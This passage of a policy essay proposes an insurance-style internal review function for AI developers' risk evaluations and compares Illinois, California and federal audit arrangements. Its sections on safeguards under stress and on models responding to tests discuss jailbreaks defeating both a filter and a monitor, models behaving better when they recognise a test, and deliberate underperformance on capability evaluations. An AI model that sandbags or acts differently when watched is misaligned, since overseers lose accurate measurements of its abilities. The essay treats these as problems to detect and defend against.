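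The function would also separate results that behave differently, as actuaries separate claims for car damage from claims for injuries. A model that solves 10 of 20 short tasks and none of 20 long ones has an overall success rate of 25%, which describes neither group. A new model that starts to solve long tasks might barely raise the overall rate.

### Comparing old results with later findings

The function would compare the success rates the developer measured before release with those found afterwards. The two can differ because users discover better instructions, outside evaluators try other methods, and researchers build better tools around the model. A developer that repeated its old tests a year later, using what people had learned since, would find out how much its first measurements had missed.

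The European Commission's Code comes close to this duty. It requires the safety margin to account for uncertainties in the assessment, and gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. But the passage does not specify how to measure that accuracy or who should do it, whereas Solvency II gives the job to the actuarial function.

The Code does give the function material to work with. Signatories monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The function would need a little more. Before release, the developer would need to save the estimate along with the exact model version, tasks, instructions, tools and scoring rule. If the developer also kept the evaluation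 team's first draft, the board could later judge whether the function's corrections had helped.

If the rate is higher after release, the first measurement may have been wrong, or the developer may have given the model new tools or trained it further, so that the later test measures a different product. The function has to find out which happened, just as an actuary has to find out whether claims rose or the insurer paid them sooner. It can compare earlier and later measurements only for abilities that can be retested. Developers have no record of AI catastrophes to compare with their estimates, which limits the analogy with insurance.

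### An opinion on release and access

An insurer's underwriting policy determines which risks it accepts, and a developer's release policy determines who can use a model, with which tools and under what restrictions. Both kinds of decision are hard to reverse, because an insurer must honour the contracts it has sold and a developer cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them.

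Some of the topics in the actuary's opinion have useful counterparts at an AI developer. Better tools make the same model more capable, just as inflation makes the same accident more expensive next year. A changing mix of customers matters to both insurers and AI developers. Anti-selection also has a parallel. If three developers start to refuse certain questions about viruses and a fourth does not, the people they turn away will go to the fourth, and its share of dangerous requests will rise although its model has not changed.

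The central question of the underwriting opinion, whether premiums will cover claims, has no counterpart at an AI developer, because developers do not charge customers for the risk of a catastrophe and most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. The function could instead tell the board what evidence each kind of release requires. If the developer runs the model as a service, evidence about the model with its safeguards may be enough. If it publishes the model's parameters, the risk estimate has to hold without the safeguards, because other people can remove them. The Code lists intermediate options, such as limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually.

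### An opinion on safeguards under stress

Safeguards reduce the harm a model can cause, much as reinsurance reduces the loss an insurer bears, and in both cases the company should know its position with and without the protection. Insurers calculate the best estimate before deducting what they expect to recover from reinsurers. Under the Code, signatories report how the risks with safeguards in place compare with the risks when the model's abilities are fully brought out.

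The safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks, which are instructions that make a model ignore its restrictions. The next table shows what a stress test might add. It assumes that people send 10,000 requests for help with an attack, that an automatic filter blocks 99% of them in ordinary conditions, and that a separate monitor catches 90% of the rest.

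| Situation | Requests that pass the filter | Requests that also escape the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Attackers find wording that gets 30% past the filter | 3,000 | 300 |
| The same wording also deceives the monitor every time | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A developer that multiplied the two ordinary failure rates would expect 10 successful requests. But 3,000 could succeed if both safeguards share a weakness, which is likely if the developer trained them on the same examples. An insurer takes a similar risk when one reinsurer provides every layer of its cover. The function should therefore test safeguards together as well as one at a time. It could also work backwards, as in a reverse stress test, and estimate how much skill and time an attacker would need to defeat all of them.

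The analogy between reinsurance and a safeguard such as a filter is otherwise loose. A reinsurer is a separate company with its own capital and a contractual duty to pay, so an actuary can study its accounts and the wording of the contract. A filter has no accounts or contract to study, and when it fails, nobody compensates the victims. The function would have to rely on attack tests, which can find ways past a safeguard but can't rule out that someone will find others.

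### What powers would the function need?

The function should not run the evaluations it judges. Self-review is common at insurers, but an AI developer could avoid it by leaving the tests to its evaluation teams. The function would still repeat samples of their work.

The function's main power should be to decide whether the developer can tell the public or a regulator that a model is below a threshold. If the function refused to confirm this, the board could still release the model, but it would have to consider the refusal and record its reasons. This power is stronger than anything in Article 48 and closer to the signed opinion that Ireland requires.

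The function would need access to the raw material. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between structural information (organisation charts, policies), procedural information (internal reports), operational information (staff interviews, incident records) and technical information (test results, logs, code). A reviewer who saw only the policies and reports could not have discovered that a test rejects correct answers. More technical access makes a review better but raises the risk that secrets leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits, and note that an in-house team exposes less information than an outside one.

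The function would also need its own computing power. Without it, a reviewer could show that ten runs were invalid but would have to ask the evaluation team to repeat them. Under the European Commission's Code, the resources for people responsible for systemic risk include computing power as well as staff, money and information.

Qualifications are harder to specify, because evaluators have no equivalent of an actuarial association with examinations and disciplinary powers. The law could copy Article 48(2) by requiring demonstrable experience and knowledge suited to the risks, and the regulator could approve the holder in advance. The holder should know statistics, have built or broken evaluations, and be able to call on biologists and security experts. Actuaries have begun to write guidance on testing AI, such as the International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence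 Models or Systems* (2025), but it covers AI in actuarial practice. An actuary would know how to learn from past errors and report uncertainty, but probably not how to bring out a model's full ability.

The pay of the function's staff would also need attention. A bonus for launching a model on time would create an obvious conflict of interest. Company shares, which often make up part of staff pay at AI developers, would create a less obvious one, since a successful launch raises their value.

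### Who would receive its reports, and when?

The function should report to the board or to the committee that oversees risk. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, is also responsible for risk assessments. A technical reviewer who worked for that executive would be judging their superior's work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the Code, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. A named technical reviewer would fit well in such a checklist.

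The regulator should also receive the function's signed opinion directly. Under the Code, developers can't redact the model report they give the AI Office, unless national security law requires it. If the opinion came with that report, managers could not summarise a refusal as "some remaining uncertainty".

A yearly cycle would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a report each January would follow three releases on average. The function should give an opinion on each major model, with its first findings ready before the company announces a release date. It should also give an opinion before wide internal use, since staff use new models before customers do. A yearly report would also compare past estimates with later findings for all models and record what the company had done about earlier recommendations.

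Some events should trigger a new opinion between releases. The first four below adapt the Code's grounds for updating a report on a model, and the others are additions:

- the model gains new tools, further training or more computing time per task;
- a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one;
- someone finds a fault in a test, or a much better method of testing;
- a condition occurs that the developer had said would undermine its case;
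- the developer changes the wording of a threshold or a scoring rule;
- a later result falls outside the range in the function's last opinion.

The Code also requires developers to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month. The function could repeat its comparison on the same schedule.

### An invented review

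A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 25% of its attempts to break into a simulated company network. Its new model succeeds in 2 of 40 runs. The evaluation team writes, "The success rate is 5%, below the threshold."

The function reads all 40 transcripts and finds that in ten of them the test environment lost its connection to a tool the model needed. The scoring software recorded these runs as failures, but the model could not have succeeded, so they contain no evidence about its ability. The correct result is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. The function also checks the two successful runs for faults, because checking only the failures would push the rate upwards.

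With so few runs, the true rate could be quite different from 6.7%. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which a result as low as 2 in 30 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{30}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{30-k} = 0.025$

The upper end is about 22% and the same method gives a lower end of about 1%, so the whole interval is still below 25%. A reviewer who stopped here would confirm the team's conclusion, but with a much smaller margin than the team believed.

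The function then looks at the developer's last three models. For each model, the table gives the success rate on the same kind of test before release and the highest rate anyone established in the year after.

| Earlier model | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% |
| B | 6% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

The rates tripled overall (60 ÷ 20), a ratio calculated in the same way as a development factor in a claims triangle. If the new model follows the pattern, its rate after release will be about 3 × 6.7% = 20%, and the interval becomes roughly 2% to 66%.

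| Evidence | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Chance of so few successes if the model is exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 40 runs | 5% | 1% to 17% | 0.1% |
| 2 successes in 30 valid runs | 6.7% | 1% to 22% | 1% |
| 2 in 30, with the rate tripling after release | 20% | 2% to 66% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows why the function would not confirm "below the threshold". A model whose success rate will triple to 25% after release has a rate of about 8.3% before it. Such a model would succeed in two or fewer of 30 runs more than half the time, so a result as low as the developer's is likely even for a model at the threshold.

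The correction is rough because it relies on three models, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the factor itself. Tripling a high rate can also give an answer above 100%. Multiplying the odds of success instead would reduce the upper end from 66% to about 50%. But if the 30 runs were repeated attempts at a few tasks, they contain less independent evidence than the formula assumes, and the interval should be wider. None of these choices brings the upper end below 25%. Even without any figure for past models, a relative rise of only 13% after release would take the 22% to the threshold, and the smallest rise so far was 150%.

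The evaluation team could reasonably object that the function's own central estimate, 20%, is still below the 25% threshold. The model passes narrowly if the developer promised only that the best estimate would be below the threshold, but fails if the developer promised to be confident that the model is below it. The developer should choose between these rules before it runs the tests, since afterwards everyone will know which one allows the release. The review assumes that the developer chose the stricter rule, which requires the upper end of the interval to be below 25%.

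If the factor of three stands, bringing the upper end below the threshold would take 55 more valid runs without a single success, or about a thousand if the model continued to succeed in 6.7% of runs. Finding out why the earlier rates tripled would take less work. The team may since have learned to bring out more of a model's ability before release, in which case the old factor is too high. The function can check this by having the team retest the pre-release version of model C with today's method, but without any techniques discovered for model C since its release. If the result is close to 30% instead of 10%, the method has improved.

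The function's report to the board could be as short as this:

- Finding 1: The evidence does not support the statement that the model is below the 25% threshold. We estimate a success rate of 20% after release, with a range of 2% to 66%. We have not concluded that the model is above the threshold.
- Finding 2: Ten of the 40 runs were invalid because of a fault in the test environment, and the team counted them as failures.
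- Finding 3: Success rates for the last three models rose about threefold after release. Nobody has established the cause.
- Recommendation 1: Remove "below the threshold" from the draft report on the model, and apply the stronger safeguards until we can confirm the claim.
- Recommendation 2: The evaluation team should repair the environment, repeat the ten runs and test model C with the current method within two weeks.
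- Recommendation 3: The board should accept or reject each recommendation in writing before it sets a release date.

Suppose the board accepts and the ten repeated runs all fail. That makes 2 successes in 40 valid runs, or 5%, with an upper end of 17%. The current method gives 27% for model C, so the remaining correction is 30 ÷ 27 ≈ 1.1 and the upper end becomes about 19%. The function would confirm that the model is below the threshold and add that the smaller correction comes from a single earlier model. The 5% is the same figure the team first reported, but the board now knows how it might be wrong, and the function has a record to check against a year later.

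## Where does the comparison with insurance break down?

In the invented review, the function could correct the evaluation team's figure because it had results from three earlier models, a numerical threshold, and a model that performed as well as it could in every run. Real reviewers may have none of these. They would also lack much of the support and oversight that actuaries have, such as a professional body and a supervisor with power over the company's licence.

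### Catastrophes leave no claims record

An actuary who underestimates motor claims finds out within a year or two, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that an AI model will help someone cause a pandemic, because that has never happened. A clean record is only weak evidence that the chance is low. If developers had run 100 advanced models for a year each without a catastrophe, the yearly chance per model could still be as high as 3%, since a 3% chance would produce such a record about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$). Even that calculation assumes that next year's models will resemble last year's.

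Insurers also estimate losses they have rarely or never seen. A weather record of 100 years has a 61% chance of containing no storm of the size expected once in 200 years ($0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$). Insurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of weather, estimate the damage each storm would do to the insured buildings, and apply the policy terms. If losses exceed €50 million in 50 of 10,000 simulated years, €50 million is the one-in-200 loss. Engineers can check parts of the model separately, because ordinary storms provide data every winter on how wind speed relates to damage.

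Asbestos is the best-known case of a liability that takes decades to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually develops decades after a worker inhales the fibres, so insurers are still paying claims on employers' policies they sold long ago. The calculation in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *UK Asbestos Working Party*, a note from 2020, multiplies three forecasts for each future year:

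$\text{Cost} = \sum_t D_t \times p_t \times c_t$

Here $D_t$ is the number of deaths from mesothelioma in year $t$, $p_t$ is the share of sufferers who successfully claim, and $c_t$ is the average cost per claimant. The forecast of deaths comes from a government model that links past exposure at work to later deaths. Few people have yet died from exposure after 1989, so the actuaries had to judge how fast exposure fell as the law became stricter. They assumed 15% a year, which removed about 4,000 deaths from the forecast. They also compared the result with that of a simpler chain-ladder model.

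The table shows how far such estimates have moved.

| What the estimate covers | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK asbestos claims, 2009 to 2040 | £4.7bn (2004) | over £9bn (2009) |
| UK mesothelioma claims, 2020 to 2050 | £7.3bn (2009) | £4.2bn (2020) |
| US insurers' total asbestos losses | $40bn (1997) | $65bn (2001), $100bn (2016) |

In 2004, the UK actuaries assumed that a third of sufferers would claim. The share rose unexpectedly to nearly two-thirds, as the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2010) acknowledged. The Actuarial Profession's *UK Asbestos Working Party Update* (2010) attributes £3.7 billion of the increase in the estimate to this change and only £0.6 billion to a higher forecast of deaths. The actuaries then assumed that the share claiming at any given age would keep rising, but it fell slightly. The 2020 estimate is lower partly for this reason,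 and partly because the actuaries now expect deaths to fall faster after the peak and court awards to grow more slowly.

Insurers incurred £3.4 billion of asbestos costs from 2009 to 2019, according to Weightmans' *UK Actuaries revise asbestos predictions*. Adding the 2020 forecasts of £4.2 billion for mesothelioma and about £0.5 billion for other diseases gives £8.1 billion. The central estimate made in 2009 for the same years was £11 billion, about a third higher, but the 2009 scenarios ranged from £5.3 billion to £33.9 billion, which includes the later figure.

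US insurers were further off. Milliman's *Asbestos* estimated that they still had about $48 billion to pay at the end of 2000, but they held only $10 billion in reserves. The figures in the table come from the rating agency A. M. Best, as reported by Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001) and Carrier Management (2016). More recently, A. M. Best kept its estimate at $100 billion and called the final loss extremely difficult to quantify, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge*.

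Insurers do estimate such losses, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, and actuaries discovered the errors only because claims kept arriving. In an essay comparing AI with nuclear power, Reddy argues that nuclear insurers could build risk models because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited the ways reactors could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly and have no base rate for catastrophes.

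The strength of this objection depends on the risk. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a developer could learn from ordinary incidents, much as insurers learn from ordinary storms. Engineered pandemics have no such record, and a technical review function could not confirm any figure for their probability. The function should present estimates of catastrophic harm as scenarios, with their assumptions stated. It could also follow the example of UK actuaries, who survey many insurers. A single developer has only a few earlier models to learn from, but several developers could pool their success rates from before and after release.

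### A success rate has no price

Correcting an underestimate of an insurer's liabilities immediately reduces its own funds, but a higher success rate on a dangerous task doesn't automatically change an AI developer's finances or duties. A developer with a threshold of 25% has no new duties if its model's rate rises from 5% to 20%. Rates on different tests also can't be added together, so a 20% success rate on a hacking test and a 10% rate on a biology test don't give a total.

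A single danger threshold matters only to a developer close to it, although developers could argue that it works like the Solvency Capital Requirement because crossing it triggers stronger safeguards. With a threshold of 25%, managers have a strong reason to argue a rate of 26% down to 24%, but little reason to find out whether a rate of 5% should be 15%.

Several thresholds would help, especially if the safeguards depended on the upper end of the interval. Suppose a developer needs basic safeguards below 10%, stronger ones from 10% to 25%, and the strictest above that. The table shows what would happen to a model that failed every run.

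| Runs, all failures | Upper end of the 95% interval | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | Strictest |
| 30 | 12% | Stronger |
| 100 | 4% | Basic |

A developer that tested too little would have to restrict its product more. This would penalize uncertainty, as the capital requirement does for insurers, and give managers a reason to pay for better tests.

The law can also define the harm. California's current law counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But nobody can turn a model's success rate on a test into an expected number of deaths without knowing how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would succeed outside the test.

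Changing the design can therefore restore much of the incentive, but it cannot give the board a single figure for all the model's risks or create a fund to absorb the loss when the estimate is wrong.

### Evaluators have no established profession

Actuaries have examinations, written standards and professional bodies that can discipline them. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

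Several organisations have started to fill the gap:

- Ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, cooperate in a network of government bodies that test AI. It published guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), in July.
- The US standards institute NIST has worked on two drafts. NIST (2026) described a preliminary consensus on automated testing in February, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported a draft method for designing evaluations, open for comment until 6 October.
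- Singapore planned to accredit private testing firms from the third quarter of the year, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).
- An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence rules for people who audit AI management systems, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). These auditors examine how a company organises its work on AI.
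- The British Standards Institution announced schemes in October that test finished applications such as chatbots and assess how companies manage a product's risks, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has also described its members' use of outside assessors in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It sees a role for them in confirming safety claims and adding expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

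None of these schemes appears to give individual evaluators a qualification they could lose for dishonest work. The nearest proposal comes from a panel that advised California's governor. According to CalMatters, the panel recommended that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. The licences would cover outside firms but not a developer's own reviewers.

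Solvency II does not require actuaries to belong to a professional association, so the lack of one for AI reviewers matters less than it first seems. But a reviewer without professional standards is in a weaker position. If they tell the board that the evaluation team did too little elicitation, they cannot cite an agreed standard for how much is enough, and the chief executive can dismiss the criticism as one person's opinion.

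Evaluators could start by agreeing on what a report must disclose, which is the subject of much of the European model standard for actuaries. They could do this before they agree on the best way to test a model. The first version might require them to report the scoring rule, the discarded runs, the effort spent on elicitation, and any change to the threshold. Examinations and discipline would take longer to set up. The objection is a good reason to expect uneven reviews in the early years, but a change in design would answer most of it.

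### Who would read the reports?

An insurer needs a licence, and the supervisor that can withdraw it can also demand to see the actuary's work. AI developers in the EU and the United States do not need a licence to train or release a model. The AI Office in Brussels comes closest to an insurance supervisor, because it receives developers' reports on their models and is part of the European Commission, which can fine them.

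New York has created a regulator with a closer link to insurance. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules for developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The same department supervises insurers, so it should know how to use an actuary's signed opinion, but it would still need staff who can read test transcripts.

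The California panel's recommendations would give regulators more information. Licensed verification organisations would send them unredacted findings, and the state could order a developer to halt a model if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations need legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to put incident reporting and shutdown powers into law, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention unredacted findings.

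The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would embed outside evaluators in AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. An internal review function has the same limit if nobody outside the company can act on its findings.

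A regulator would need smaller powers as well as the power to shut down a model. In the invented review, the main finding was that 30 valid runs did not support the claim "below the threshold". That would not justify an emergency order, so a regulator with no other strong power would probably do nothing. A regulator with smaller powers could require the developer to repeat the test, apply the stronger safeguards in the meantime, or stop making the claim. Insurance supervisors have a similar range of powers. Legislators could fill this gap, so it is not a reason to reject the insurance model, but until they do, an American developer could ignore its reviewers with few legal consequences.

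### A yearly review is too slow

Giving an opinion on each major model, as in the design above, solves the problem of timing but not of workload. If a full review takes six weeks and the developer releases an update every three weeks, a team that works on one model at a time can review only about half of the 17 updates in a year. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that evaluation has to keep pace with updates, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

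Insurers have a partial solution. Between full valuations, actuaries often adjust the last estimate for payments and new policies, and redo the full calculation if something important has changed. Technical reviewers of AI models could likewise examine only how an update differs from the last model they reviewed in full.

But small changes can add up. Suppose the last full review put the upper end of the interval at 16%, the threshold is 25%, and the developer needs a new full review only if a single update adds more than 3 points. Four updates that each add 2.5 points would take the figure to 26% without triggering a review. If the rule instead required a review once the total change since the last full review reached 5 points, the second update would trigger one.

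The function also could not measure such small changes reliably. To detect a rise of 2.5 points from a rate of 16%, it would need a standard error of about 1 point, which takes roughly 2,700 runs of each version. A full review every few months would therefore be sensible even if no update seemed important. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that a commercial scheme already combines a standard audit with quarterly retesting of AI agents. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in promoting such schemes.

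Reviewers can check the tasks, the automatic grading and the test environment while the developer is still training the model, leaving only the new runs and the elicitation for the weeks before release. With these changes, the speed of AI development does not rule out a review like the actuarial function's, provided that major releases wait for the reviewers' opinion.

### Models can respond to a test

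An actuary's choice of a low development factor doesn't make drivers crash less often, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also adapt to the person it thinks is asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the supposed user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI developer. Older models sometimes showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

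People's reactions can also make insurance figures less reliable. A. M. Best gave the repeatedly changing strategies of asbestos victims' lawyers as one reason why asbestos costs are so hard to forecast. A manager who knows that the reserve depends on payments can tell the claims department to pay more slowly in December. An actuary can detect that slowdown by counting closed claims, but the equivalent check on an AI model depends partly on the model's cooperation.

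Running more tests does not help, because the error is systematic. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 40% of attempts but deliberately fails half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Evaluators measure a rate of about 20%. With 30 runs, the 95% interval is about 8% to 39%, which leaves doubt about whether the model is below a 25% threshold. With 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 18% to 23%, and the developer can claim with apparent confidence that the model is below the threshold.

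The function could ask the developer to train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward it for success. A model that deliberately underperformed would lose reward, so the training should bring out some of the hidden ability. This is a reasonable remedy for capability evaluations, although the function could not prove that the training had brought out all of the model's ability.

Safety evaluations are harder to repair, because they measure what a model chooses to do. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. The function could compare these samples with the test results. If a model misbehaved in 0.1% of tests but in 1% of its ordinary work inside the company, the board would know that the tests were misleading. Jacob Steinhardt,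 who leads Transluce, pointed out that sampling does not let anyone anticipate a new problem. The sample might also miss rare misbehaviour.

The most damaging objection is that a model might be able to recognise tests and hide that it has done so. If it can, the function can still find invalid runs and wrong scores, and report that a test is misleading, but good test results alone should not allow it to confirm that the model will behave well. The developer would have to rely on precautions that work even if the model misbehaves, such as limited access and human approval for risky actions, and the function could test those precautions instead.

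### Too few people can do the work

Reviewing a model's evaluations takes several kinds of expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. According to CNBC, most independent evaluators with this knowledge work in a few small nonprofits. Much of the remaining expertise is in the developers' own teams, whose work the function would review.

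That is partly an argument for an internal function, as it is at insurers. AI developers would also need few reviewers. If ten developers each needed 15, the total would be 150, whereas the EU's many insurers above a very small size all need an actuarial function. But if those 150 included many of the best evaluators, moving them to the review team would weaken the tests they then review.

Reviewers' careers are a further problem. Someone who criticises a team this year may want to join it next year, or may have built the tests they must now judge. Outside evaluators face similar pressure. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. Embedding outsiders in a company does not remove the pressure, because they may come to see its staff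 as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was a recipe for "cultural capture".

A rule could bar reviewers from judging tests they helped build in the previous two years, and the board could control their appointment and pay. These measures would protect reviewers but would shrink the pool further.

Many useful checks do not require rare skills, however. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified relied on software engineers who compared the hidden tests with the problem descriptions. In the invented review, a careful reader with some knowledge of statistics could have found the ten invalid runs. Elicitation and the assessment of biological risks need specialists. The function could borrow them for a few weeks from a government institute or another developer, under strict secrecy rules. The shortage of specialists would limit how many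 models the function could examine in depth, so a new function should start with the few thresholds where a mistake would be most dangerous.

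## Would outside auditors or insurers do the job better?

The technical reviewers described so far would be employees of the company whose work they check. American lawmakers have mostly preferred outsiders. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, and California will designate auditors that developers may choose to hire. Some writers on AI law would give the job to insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk.

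### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds that the similar laws in California and New York do not require audits.

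From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models and applies safeguards. Each year it must also hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

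The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's signed report must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Even on request, these officials are entitled only to a redacted version.

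The audit's main weakness is that it tests compliance with rules the developer largely writes for itself. In the invented review, the evaluation team ran 40 tests, ten of which were invalid. If the developer's framework promised "at least 40 runs", an auditor could count all 40 and report that the company had kept its promise. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one.

The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could also ask whether "below the threshold" was misleading. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a team that had overlooked a fault in its test environment could probably rely on that exemption.

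A yearly audit, like a yearly report, would also come too late for most releases. The Act partly makes up for this by having developers send the state quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Publication may be the stronger deterrent, because customers and investors will be able to read that an auditor found a material deviation.

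### California regulates auditors, but developers need not hire them

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. These organisations may charge developers market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

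SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer's main legal reason to volunteer is the effect an audit can have in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from finding a lenient certifier, but also less reason to be audited at all.

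The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting a covered audit, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

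California's AB 1405 has a stricter rule on conflicts of interest than the Illinois Act. It bars an auditor with any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The Illinois Act prohibits only a "financial interest", which it does not define. Accenture had a joint business group with Anthropic when Anthropic named it as an evaluator. It might pass the Illinois test if neither company owned a stake in the other, but would find the Californian test harder to pass. The California legislature did weaken AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars it only during the audit.

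The public may learn little from these audits, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at each developer.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot of another version of this idea, in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations that report to federal overseers. If Congress passed a sufficiently similar audit requirement, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of the state's.

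### The White House Accord includes an internal team

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) require each company to have:

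- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

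This is closer to an insurer's arrangements than either state's law is, because it combines an internal team, an outside reviewer and the board. But the four commitments do not give the internal team a right to information, protect it from managers or require it to write an opinion. Its task is also ambiguous, since checking that "controls, monitoring, and detection" work could include checking whether a capability evaluation is valid, or only whether the monitoring software is running.

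According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense. Unless that happens, a company can break them without a legal penalty. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Illinois | California | White House Accord |
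|---|---|---|---|
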